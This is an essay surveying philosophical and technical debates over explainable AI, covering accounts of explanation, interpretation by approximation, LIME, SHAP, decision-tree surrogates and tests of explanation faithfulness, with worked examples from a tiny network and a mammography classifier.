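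The statistical case is less straightforward, because a newly discovered relevant fact can change how probable the outcome is. Suppose doctors learn that Jones had a penicillin-resistant strain, which made recovery unlikely. Erasmus and colleagues say that the explanation has become less successful but is still an explanation. Yet Hempel required the explanans to make the outcome probable, and Erasmus and colleagues themselves say earlier that facts which make a disease improbable cannot explain it. They could defend the thesis better by saying that the explanation fails because of the content of the new fact, not because adding it makes the explanation longer.

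They also reject an easier argument for their conclusion. On a view associated with the philosopher Carl Craver, explanations are the physical things that produce a phenomenon, not descriptions of them, so every network would have an explanation simply because it exists. Erasmus and colleagues think this argument doesn't address the demand for explainable AI, because people who ask for it want an account that someone can give them.

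### Irrelevant premises

Henry Kyburg raised a problem for the deductive account. Someone casts a spell on a sample of salt and puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the spell has nothing to do with the result.

Erasmus and colleagues consider a milder version, in which the explainer keeps the premise that all salt dissolves and adds claims about hexed salt. They say these claims make the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. If the explainer said that *only* hexed salt dissolves, there would be no explanation, because the premise would be false. They add that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way a spell is.

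This does not solve the original problem, where the hexed premise is the only law. Networks also contain similar irrelevant details. When a hidden unit outputs 0, as the tiny network's first unit does for −3, the weight that the output unit gives it makes no difference to the prediction. A full list of weights still includes that weight, with no sign that it is irrelevant to this prediction. A ResNet-18 also uses rectified units, many of which output 0 for any given scan.

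James Woodward's account of explanation deals with this problem by requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The salt would have dissolved without the spell, so the spell does not explain why it dissolved. In the tiny network, changing the input to −4 changes the output, but changing the irrelevant weight does not.

Erasmus and colleagues agree that Woodward's account may be useful. But Woodward also wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they think affects how good an explanation is, not whether it is one. This reply doesn't settle the question of relevance, because whether salt dissolves without a spell doesn't depend on what anyone finds satisfying. They also had little reason to resist Woodward's account, which suits networks unusually well because engineers can try out any of the changes it relies on.

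### Whether a list of weights explains anything

Suppose a radiologist asks why a network graded a scan as heterogeneous, and an engineer provides the network's 11 million weights, the pixel values and the whole calculation. The deductive account counts this as an explanation, although it is only a record of what the network computed. It proves that the grade had to be "heterogeneous" without identifying which features of the tissue mattered. Hempel thought that explanations help us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. No person could come to expect the grade in this way, because working through an image of the usual size for a ResNet-18 would take more than fifty years at one multiplication a second.

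Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein defended pragmatic accounts, which make an explanation's success depend partly on its context or audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) applies this idea to AI. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is a correct answer to a question, and on a pragmatic theory it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. The paper favours the pragmatic view, arguing that explainable AI is pointless if its users do not understand it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also puts understanding first. He argues that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot meet the usual requirement that an explanation be true, and that researchers can relax this requirement if they focus on understanding.

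Erasmus and colleagues give three replies. First, people can choose whichever of the four accounts suits their purpose, so context can matter without being part of the definition of explanation. Second, pragmatists also accept the common structure of explanandum, explanans and connecting process, and only add to it. Third, and in their view most importantly, most theories hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it, plus some further condition that depends partly on the person. On these theories, people cannot understand what they cannot explain, but they can explain something without understanding it, as students often do.

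The third reply shows that the two ideas can be separated, but it will not convince a pragmatist, who defines explanation partly in terms of its audience. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which is still a proof even though the deduction is too long to hold in mind. But the two sides dispute whether a deduction that proves its conclusion also explains it.

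Räz takes the opposite view on this point. He writes that citing everything that led to an output, including the model, its training and its data, "is not an explanation", because nobody can grasp it. For him, an explanation must be both grounded in facts and graspable. For scientific explanations, he thinks that what counts as graspable depends on agreement among scientists rather than each individual's judgement, and that scientists can be wrong about it.

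In Räz's terms, the difficulty that Páez raises is how to meet both requirements at once. The list of weights is completely true, but no one can grasp it. A simplified account is easier to grasp, but usually distorts some of the facts.

A more specific question can make this easier. The radiologist may want to know why the network chose "heterogeneous" *rather than* "scattered". The answer then needs to cover only what separates those two grades for scans like this one. The contrast matters to patients because heterogeneous tissue counts as dense, and when the hospital introduced the network, 30 US states required that women be told if they had dense breasts. Van Fraassen drew attention to such contrasts, and some researchers have suggested that all explanations involve them.

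Räz disagrees. He argues that the question "Why did this person get this prediction?" includes no alternative, and that a full description of the model answers it if the model is simple enough. The seven lines about the tiny network are such an answer. He adds that a contrast can hide what most needs explaining. A loan applicant who asks which changes to their application would have reversed the decision takes the bank's model for granted, and so does not ask why the bank used that model instead of another. He also rejects the extreme view that context alone decides what counts as an answer, because the model determines which changes would reverse the decision, regardless of what the applicant wants to hear. Erasmus and colleagues could accept all of this, since they hold that context can determine which explanation to give.

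### The objection from unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the indefeasibility argument for all four accounts but finds that it fails for a fifth influential one, the *unificationist* account of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher. Kitcher started from theories that explain a great deal with very little. Newtonian mechanics, for example, explains the paths of planets, the flight of projectiles and the tides with a few laws.

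Kitcher describes such theories as sets of argument patterns. A pattern is a series of sentences with letters in place of some terms, and instructions for filling in the letters. In Newtonian mechanics, the letters stand for quantities such as masses, positions and velocities. A set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, needs fewer kinds of premise, and has stricter instructions. Complexity can therefore make a theory less explanatory by adding kinds of premise.

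Prasetya applies these tests to the breast-density network. The network's instructions are strict, since only pixel values can replace the letters in the first layer. But it covers only images of breast tissue, and it has a huge number of premises, because each weight is a premise. Prasetya concludes that networks are not explainable in the unificationist sense. The limits of human minds are not the reason, because unificationists regard an efficient system of beliefs as an objective kind of understanding.

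Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that adding the description of a network can make a body of science less unified. But they argue that a derivation from a less unified body is still an explanation, though it may advance understanding less. They say that unification measures the quality of whole theories, while their thesis concerns single explanations. They also find some unity in AI research, where gradient descent features in the analysis of many different systems and the ResNet-18 design can sort images into 1,000 categories.

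If derivations from less unified sets also count as explanations, so does the one that cites the spell on the hexed salt. Kitcher excluded it by counting a derivation as an explanation only if it belonged to the set that unifies best. That set has no separate pattern for hexed salt, because a pattern about salt in general covers all the cases.

A better reply to Prasetya is that one can treat a network's weights as Newtonian mechanics treats the masses of planets, as values that replace letters in a pattern and not as new kinds of premise. The pattern then needs only a few sentences, stating that each unit computes a weighted sum, applies a fixed rule and passes on the result, and that the network outputs the most probable category. It covers a vast number of networks and tasks. Networks would then be explainable even in the unificationist sense, but the radiologist would learn no more from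 this pattern than from the list of weights. Prasetya proposes replacing the question "Are AI systems explainable?" with "In what sense are they explainable?", and Erasmus and Brunet agree.

### Accuracy and explainability

Erasmus and colleagues deny that complex networks are less explainable than simple ones. They argue that any trade-off is between accuracy and how well people can understand the explanations. Their view avoids an odd conclusion. Many people believe that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate, because hard problems require complex networks. If that is true, and people need explanations to judge whether a system is trustworthy, then more accurate systems are harder to judge, even though accuracy should count in a system's favour.

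A developer who thinks that complexity destroys explanation has to build a simpler network, which may be less accurate, but one who thinks that the explanation already exists can keep the network and look for an easier-to-understand version of it.

The worry about trust remains, however, because people who ask for explanations to help them judge a system want explanations they can use. The argument is therefore just as strong with "understandable" in place of "explainable". Anyone who rejects its conclusion would have to show that people can judge a system without understanding it, for example by testing it on patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, at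 the same rate of false alarms, though this does not settle what explains the system's accuracy.

A model that people can understand is not always less accurate. Räz cites evidence that models simple enough for people to understand can perform about as well as opaque ones on data in tables, such as a bank's records of its applicants, and he concludes that people should prefer the simpler models in those cases. That evidence does not cover images such as mammograms.

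## Turning an explanation into one that someone can understand

If a radiologist asks why a network graded a scan as dense and receives 11 million weights, they will want an explanation that is easier to follow. Erasmus and colleagues call the step from the first explanation to the easier one an interpretation. The explanation that someone finds hard to understand is the *interpretandum*, and the one that replaces it is the *interpretans*. Each is a complete explanation, with its own explanandum, explanans and connecting process. The process of interpretation shows how the two are related.

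For the tiny network that computes absolute values, the interpretandum could be the seven-line deduction from the weights to the output 3. The interpretans could be that the network outputs the distance between its input and zero, and that −3 is three away from zero. The process of interpretation is the proof that the network computes the absolute value of any input. Without this proof, a reader would have no reason to think that the interpretans is about the network.

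Engineers also speak of interpreting data or a network. Erasmus and colleagues treat these phrases as shorthand for interpreting an explanation that involves the data or the network. In *GFGE*, by contrast, interpretation is a person's own reading of information, shaped by what they already believe, and explanation is an attempt to convey a meaning to someone else.

### Total and partial interpretation

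A *total* interpretation changes every part of an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation of the breast-density network that mentions v throughout and concludes that v is relevant to the grade. A reader who doesn't know what v stands for learns little from it. If someone finds that v stands for tissue that looks white on the scan, they can replace v everywhere. The new explanation has a different explanandum, since it explains why white tissue is relevant to the grade.

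A *partial* interpretation keeps the explanandum but changes other parts of the explanation. If the explanandum is the tiny network's output of 3, we could replace the premises about its units with the single law h(x) = |x|, which changes the explanans and the deduction. A partial interpretation could also keep the premises and change only the deduction, as a short proof of the four-colour theorem would.

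In total interpretation, unlike partial interpretation, a person who asks about one thing receives an explanation of another, and it isn't obvious why that should help. A radiologist may follow an explanation in terms of tissue density more easily than one in terms of whiteness, but it helps with the original question only if substituting density for whiteness is justified. Even then, Erasmus and colleagues say, the similarity of two phenomena only suggests where to look for a helpful explanation. It doesn't guarantee that understanding one will bring understanding of the other, because too much depends on the person. They examine two relations that can justify the substitution: approximation and isomorphism.

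### Local and global interpretation

One explanation is *local* relative to another if its explanandum is a subset of the other's. The law of gravitation, together with the masses and distances of the eight planets, explains the force between each of the 28 pairs. Someone who cares only about Earth can set one of the two masses in the law to Earth's and explain just the seven forces that involve Earth. This second explanation is local relative to the first, which is *global* by comparison.

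The tiny network gives an even simpler case. For positive inputs, the rule |x| reduces to g(x) = x, a straight line that matches the network exactly, but this explanation covers only half of the inputs.

Restricting an explanation does not always make it understandable. The weighted sum that describes a large network near one image still has a coefficient for every pixel. Popular methods therefore also simplify the explanation.

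### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It generates many altered copies of the input and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to these outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. Each coefficient is a feature attribution, which shows how strongly, and in which direction, one part of the input affects the output for inputs close to the original. For images, LIME usually hides patches of pixels, so each coefficient belongs to a patch.

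For the tiny network and the input 0.6, copies between 0.4 and 0.8 give exactly the line g(x) = x. Near the bend at zero, the result depends on how far the copies spread. For the input 0.1, with all copies counting equally, the best line has a slope of 1 if the copies lie between 0 and 0.2, about 0.48 if they range from −0.2 to 0.4, and about 0.17 if they range from −0.8 to 1.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction, and the players are the features of the input. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants an average risk score of 0.2 and gives one applicant 0.9. Keeping only her low income and taking the other details from other applicants gives an average score of 0.4. Keeping only her earlier default gives 0.5.

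| Order in which the facts become known | Added by low income | Added by earlier default |
|---|---|---|
| income, then default | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| default, then income | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| average | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The averages are the SHAP values, and they add up to 0.7, the whole difference to be explained. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown features, so for neural networks the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

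The two methods can give very different scores for the same prediction. If the tiny network's inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, its average output is 1/2. For the input 0.5, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives a slope of 1, because raising the input slightly raises the output by the same amount. SHAP gives the input a score of 0, because the output is exactly average. Both results are correct, since the slope measures how the output would change if the input changed a little, while the SHAP score measures how far this output is from the average.

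Erasmus and colleagues classify LIME and SHAP as local and approximative. They say that both methods measure the distance between inputs and fit a simple model near one of them. This description is accurate for LIME but less accurate for SHAP, whose scores also depend on the average over all inputs. Whether an interpretation is partial depends on the explanation it starts from. If an engineer starts with the full calculation behind one score, SHAP changes the explanandum from the score to its difference from the average.

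### Distillation, and what accuracy costs

An interpretation by approximation replaces the network's function f(x) with a function g(x) that gives similar outputs and that people are expected to find easier to understand. One measure of the difference between the two is the integral of the squared error (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs.

If g is a straight line, the best approximation to the tiny network on inputs from −1 to 1 is flat, at the average output of 1/2. The function is symmetrical, so tilting the line worsens the fit on one side by more than it improves it on the other. The flat line's integrated squared error is 1/6. Anyone who relied on this line would conclude that the input makes no difference, although the input alone determines the output.

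A decision tree can do better. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, such as whether x is greater than 1/2, and ends in a leaf that gives the output. In *distillation*, engineers train a simple model to imitate a complex one. They generate as many inputs as they like, record the network's output for each, and train the simple model on these pairs. The simple model, here a decision tree, is called a surrogate.

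The best tree with three leaves outputs 3/4 for inputs below −1/2 or above 1/2, and 1/4 for those in between. A larger tree can divide the positive inputs into n intervals of equal width, and the negative inputs in the same way. The two intervals that meet at zero have the same best output, so they can share a leaf, and the tree has 2n − 1 leaves. In an interval of width w, the best constant output has an integrated squared error of w³/12. There are 2n intervals of width 1/n, so the total error is 2n × (1/n)³ ÷ 12 = 1/(6n²).

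| n | Leaves | Integrated squared error | Largest error for any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 19 | 1/600 | 1/20 |
| 100 | 199 | 1/60,000 | 1/200 |

Using ten times as many intervals makes the squared error a hundred times smaller but the tree about ten times larger. A person can remember three leaves, but with 19 they have to look up the answer and may not notice that all the leaves follow one simple rule.

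Training may not find these best possible trees, because the common procedure chooses one split at a time. For evenly spread inputs, its first split falls near 0.62 or −0.62 instead of at 1/2. After the second split, the error is about 0.046, compared with 1/24 (about 0.042) for the best tree with three leaves.

Trees can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so in principle engineers can distil any network that computes such a function into a tree. Erasmus and colleagues note that useful networks tend to produce very large trees. Engineers can limit a tree's size, but the tree then becomes less accurate. As accuracy rises, the benefit of leaving things out disappears, and the tree's only remaining advantage is that some people may find trees more familiar than networks. Erasmus and colleagues accept this trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

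### Why understanding does not carry over

When two descriptions match exactly, Erasmus and colleagues speak of interpretation by *isomorphism*. The tiny network's function has several such descriptions:

- max(0, x) + max(0, −x)
- √(x²)
- x if x is positive, and −x otherwise
- the distance between x and zero

All four give the same output for every input, but a person can understand one without understanding the others. A child who can measure distances on a number line may never have seen a square root. Erasmus and colleagues compare this to understanding an English sentence but not its equivalent in another language. Mathematically equivalent versions may not be equally easy to understand, because understanding depends on how something is presented and on what the person already knows.

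This failure of understanding to carry over between equivalent descriptions also makes such interpretations useful. Someone who cannot understand a network may still understand an exact equivalent in more familiar terms. This helps them understand the network only if they also know that the two are equivalent. A radiologist who can follow every branch of a tree, but does not know how the tree relates to the network, still does not understand the network.

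Methods other than decision trees can also approximate a network in familiar terms. Nearest-neighbour methods, for example, predict from the most similar stored cases. A radiologist who is used to comparing scans might find this easier to follow than a tree's list of thresholds.

Logicians have a formal notion of interpretation, which inspired the definition of interpretability in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). For Alfred Tarski and his co-authors, a theory T is interpretable in a theory S if some translation turns every theorem of T into a theorem of S. This can hold even if S is harder to follow than T. Erasmus and colleagues also require the second explanation to be more understandable than the first, which we can't check with logic alone.

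### Whether simple models are easy to understand

Erasmus and colleagues do not say what makes one explanation more understandable than another. They admit that judging whether an interpretation has succeeded requires first deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding, and they leave that decision to other theories and the social sciences. Many engineers assume that simple models, such as weighted sums and decision trees, have those features.

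Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines this assumption. He considers only whether people can grasp the function that a model computes, which is the subject of Zednik's what-questions. He takes two signs of grasping from the philosophical literature: the ability to work out what would happen if something changed, and the ability to anticipate a model's general behaviour without calculating.

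In a weighted sum, a given change in one input has the same effect everywhere, so a person who knows how the model responds to changes at one point knows how it responds at every other. Decision trees lack this property, since the output in one region doesn't indicate the output in the next. People understand a tree by seeing in its branching diagram how it divides up the inputs. Räz finds no mathematical property that explains why both kinds of model are easy to understand. Continuity doesn't explain it, for instance, because weighted sums are continuous but the output of a small tree can jump from one value to another.

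These models are not always easy to understand either. A weighted sum of a thousand inputs is hard to grasp as a whole. A decision tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of data, however complicated, so only small trees are easy to understand, and there is no sharp boundary between small and large.

Räz also discusses a more general method, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). It builds models from pairs of functions of the form max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), where t is the point at which both functions bend. If t is 0, these are the two hidden units of the tiny network, and their sum is exactly |x|. MARS therefore needs only two terms to reproduce a function that a tree with 19 leaves still gets slightly wrong. The size of an accurate surrogate depends on its building blocks as well as on the network, so the table above shows how large a surrogate must be to reach a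 given accuracy only for one kind of tree.

Räz draws from such cases four dimensions along which models become harder to understand: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the complexity of the curve for any single input, and the interactions between inputs. For example, the inputs interact in a network that computes |x₁ + x₂|. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2 if x₂ is 0, but lowers it from 2 to 1 if x₂ is −3, so no curve for x₁ alone could show both effects. Generalised additive models, which Räz also discusses, rule out interactions but allow a complicated curve for each input, while MARS allows some interactions but uses simpler pieces. Neither is more understandable in every respect, and Räz doubts that a single scale could rank them.

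He does identify the easiest models, which are the constant functions. A constant function is both a weighted sum with all its weights at zero and a tree with a single leaf. But the best straight line for the tiny network was a constant function, and it showed nothing of what the network does. Erasmus and colleagues therefore need a standard of similarity as well as one of understandability, or a constant function would count as the best interpretation of any network.

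Räz compares interpretability to proof in mathematics. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, we can state clearly what people understand about a particular tree or weighted sum without a general definition of "interpretable", so Räz does not conclude that the term is meaningless.

According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on research into the internal workings of neural networks, the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to do. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its performance.

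Erasmus and colleagues welcome this dependence. They suspect that the demand for simple models comes from having a mixed audience in mind, including clinicians, patients and the public, for whom simplicity may be the only common standard. If engineers instead produced a different interpretation for each kind of user, they could keep complex and accurate networks. But as Räz describes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, a simplified account can mislead laypeople who aren't told what it leaves out, and explaining the omissions can overwhelm them. An expert could guide each person through the differences, but that takes far more effort than writing one summary for everyone.

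### Whether there is an explanation to start from

Beisbart and Räz object to the theory's starting point. Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable, they write, want to understand a model and its behaviour; they do not already have an explanation that they want to interpret. Beisbart and Räz call the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative", and would prefer to treat the two words as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding.

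Their survey shows that researchers use "interpretable" in different ways. Some call a system interpretable if people can understand its operations, and others if people can extract relevant knowledge from it about relationships in the data. A network could meet only the second condition if it helped scientists find a pattern but its calculations remained obscure. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which comes from studying a trained model's inputs and outputs. The theory of Erasmus and colleagues fits post-hoc methods best. It is less useful to researchers who build a model to be understandable from the outset, since they have no difficult explanation to replace.

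The objection succeeds if, as Räz thinks, an account nobody can grasp is not an explanation. The list of 11 million weights then cannot be an interpretandum. But much of the theory still holds if we call the list a complete description instead. LIME still replaces the list with something that covers fewer inputs, and distillation replaces it with something that gives slightly different outputs. The theory only has to drop the claim that the relation holds between two explanations.

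In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that surrogate models fail Erasmus and colleagues' own standard for explanation. They hold that an explanation must be true, but a surrogate does not compute what the network computes. For the input 0.6, the tree with three leaves outputs 0.75 and the tiny network outputs 0.6. A deduction that treats the tree as a law about the network has a false premise and a false conclusion, so it explains nothing. Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations of complex models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary.

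Rudin's argument is too strong for the tiny network, because "the distance from zero" is completely faithful to it and much easier to understand than a list of weights. But nobody knows how many large networks have equally convenient descriptions, and most surrogates are only approximate.

An approximate surrogate can still support a true explanation if someone states how far off it may be. The output of the tree with three leaves is never more than 1/4 away from the network's, so the network's output for 0.6 must lie between 1/2 and 1. This is true, though less precise than the original explanandum. Engineers rarely have such a guarantee for every input of a large network, and someone then has to check case by case whether the surrogate misleads its users. Beisbart and Räz suggest instead requiring explanations to be true but allowing that people can gain some understanding from models that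 are not. Scientists can use a simplified model without believing anything false, as long as they know where it goes wrong.

Páez also argues that the theory cannot cover global interpretation. The four accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues rely on explain particular facts, whereas a surrogate for a whole network is supposed to explain a function, which is more like a law. Hempel and Oppenheim said in 1948 that they had no solution to the problem of explaining laws. Erasmus and colleagues can reply that their explanandum for the absolute-value network is a set of outputs, each of which is a particular fact. Their definition of "local" requires only such sets, because it compares one set of outputs with another.

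### What the theory can settle

Suppose that one engineer gives the radiologist a heatmap for one of her scans, and another gives her a small tree distilled from the whole network. The heatmap highlights a bright area near the edge of the scan, but the tree has no question about that area. On the theory of Erasmus and colleagues, the two interpretations have different explananda, since the heatmap concerns one grade and the tree concerns all of them. The bright area may have decided this grade but matter for hardly any others, in which case a small tree would leave it out. To find out whether the engineers disagree, the radiologist can check which grade the tree gives her scan. If it differs from the network's grade, the tree is a poor approximation of the network there and cannot count against the heatmap.

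The theory does not determine which of the two she should use. If she is deciding whether to accept this grade, the heatmap is at least about the right scan. To decide which kinds of scan to send to the network at all, she needs a global explanation, even if it is less accurate. Whether she would understand either one depends on her, and finding out takes experiments with users.

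## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

The radiologist's heatmap can be easy to follow even if the area it highlights didn't affect the grade. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model does. It doesn't depend on whether the model is right, so a faithful heatmap for the tank network would highlight clouds.

Nobody has a correct answer to compare the heatmap with. Annotators can mark where a tumour is, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that they cannot mark what evidence a network relied on. If the network uses the tissue around the tumour, a test that scores heatmaps by their overlap with the tumour will give a faithful heatmap a low score.

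### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can understand directly, because such models provide their own explanations. Her claim that explanations of complex models "must be wrong" is part of this argument.

A surrogate that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin concludes too quickly that people can trust neither model, since anyone who can run both can check whether they agree on the case at hand. But two models can also make the same prediction in different ways. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate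 could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race that the original model doesn't contain. Rudin thinks ProPublica mistook a surrogate's rule for the original model's when it analyzed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a weighted sum that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

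An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. Rudin shows two almost identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network used for each label, but not how it used them.

Rudin's alternative for predicting rearrest is a model with three rules about age and past crimes, which is as accurate as COMPAS. Where no understandable model performs well enough, people have to use an imperfect explanation or none, and the kind of errors in the explanation matters.

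### Harmless and harmful falsehoods

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates by comparing them to scientific models that are false on purpose. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as if they never interacted. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Philosophers call such assumptions *idealisations*. They simplify a model, show which factors make no difference, and bring out one causal pattern among many. Fleisher thinks LIME has the same benefits. Its weighted sum is simple, and it gives minor features a coefficient of zero. It also considers only small changes to the input, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

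This answers the objection that a surrogate can't give understanding because it computes a different function. It does not show that any particular surrogate does give understanding, and Fleisher admits that many current uses lack the support that good scientific models have. Physicists know that the gas law works at low pressure and high temperature, and they can calculate how little the neglected interactions contribute there. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a local surrogate is likewise accurate only for one "slice" of a model, but a loan applicant rarely knows where that slice ends.

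Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations", objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim for, not whether they achieve it. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers capped the spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 km but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the simplification. The distance mattered to the question people were asking, whereas collisions between molecules barely affect the pressure of a thin, hot gas.

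Sullivan takes the standard for this from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose *minimalist* view is that an idealisation may omit or distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Sullivan treats this view as a working hypothesis about what explanation methods try to do, and examines the methods in four steps.

| Step | Condition for success | Where common methods risk failing |
|---|---|---|
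| Purpose | the explanation's purpose suits the setting | LIME's creators aimed for trust, which may or may not require understanding |
| Practice | the way of simplifying is justified and fits the purpose | few researchers have worked out which practice their methods follow |
| Ideals and rules | the method passes a test that puts its ideals into practice | LIME and SHAP do not match the original model perfectly, and attackers can mislead them |
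| Explanation for users | users know its purpose and its limits | researchers often present advice on reversing a decision as an account of how the model works |

For the third step, Sullivan considers several rules. The *map* rule requires the surrogate to match the original model's output for every input. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because a surrogate that used race in place of age and criminal history could pass. The *elimination* rule requires the original model to make the same decision when we remove any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Either rule can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability. A relaxed rule may be enough for an engineer looking for faults, but an applicant who has been refused wants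 the actual reason, not the most probable one.

Counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would reverse a decision, come from the original model itself and so seem safer, but someone still has to choose which change to report. If a model refused a loan mainly because of the applicant's gender, the advice to pay off a debt could be correct and useful while hiding the discrimination. Sullivan accepts such advice if the lender presents it as advice and not as the reason for the refusal. The advice must then meet a different standard, because it must take account of how paying off the debt would affect the applicant's other circumstances.

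Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of molecular bonds for different purposes. An attack designed to make LIME's explanations misleading, for instance, did not work on SHAP. But there is no agreed rule for combining explanations that conflict, and seeing several explanations at once can confuse people, so this approach suits engineers better than applicants.

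### Removing features

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests the elimination rule, but one common measure comes close to doing so. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes *sufficiency*, how far a prediction drops when only the top-scoring features remain, and *comprehensiveness*, how far it drops when those features are removed.

These two measures can conflict. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a low income or an earlier default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only the low income does well on sufficiency, because the model still refuses the applicant if we remove the default. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because the model also refuses the applicant if we remove the low income. An explanation that cites only the default gets the same two results, since either factor is enough for a refusal and neither is necessary. *Navigating Disagreement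 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses such conflicts. To choose a measure, one first has to decide what the explanation is meant to show.

Removing a feature is also difficult, because a network needs a number for every pixel. Engineers fill the gap with a *baseline*, such as black, a blur or random noise. A mammogram with a black square in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the square itself may cause a change in the grade. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of baseline strongly affects which attribution method comes out best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, adds that results also depend on how large the removed patches are and whether the test measures the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. Some researchers retrain the network without the top-scoring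 features, but this tests a different network from the one whose prediction needed explaining. In one such benchmark, several methods did little better than a random ranking.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a particular set of changes. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and if the model has been trained to handle them. For example, if the test hides words from a language model, the model must have been trained on texts with hidden words. This makes the claim narrower, but users know exactly what the test has established.

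### Scrambling the network

An older kind of test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This erased everything the network had learned, so a heatmap that depended on that learning should have changed.

Plain gradients, which mark each pixel by how much a slight change to it would affect the output, passed this test. So did GradCAM, which uses a late layer to mark larger regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps throughout. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most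 of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

People are poor judges of such heatmaps by eye. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. This multiplication lets the picture show through, so the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the correlation between the new scores and the original ones, taking their signs into account, had fallen to zero almost at once.

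*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. When a picture contains a single object, the heatmaps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. Failure on such pictures is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

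### When methods disagree

Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, counts disagreement between explanation methods among the biggest problems for explainable AI. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreement. Almost all of them thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. But they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, and most also looked for agreement on the order and direction of the effects.

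Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method scored highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than a tenth of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, but the rankings of individual pixels by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001. The researchers also asked people how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

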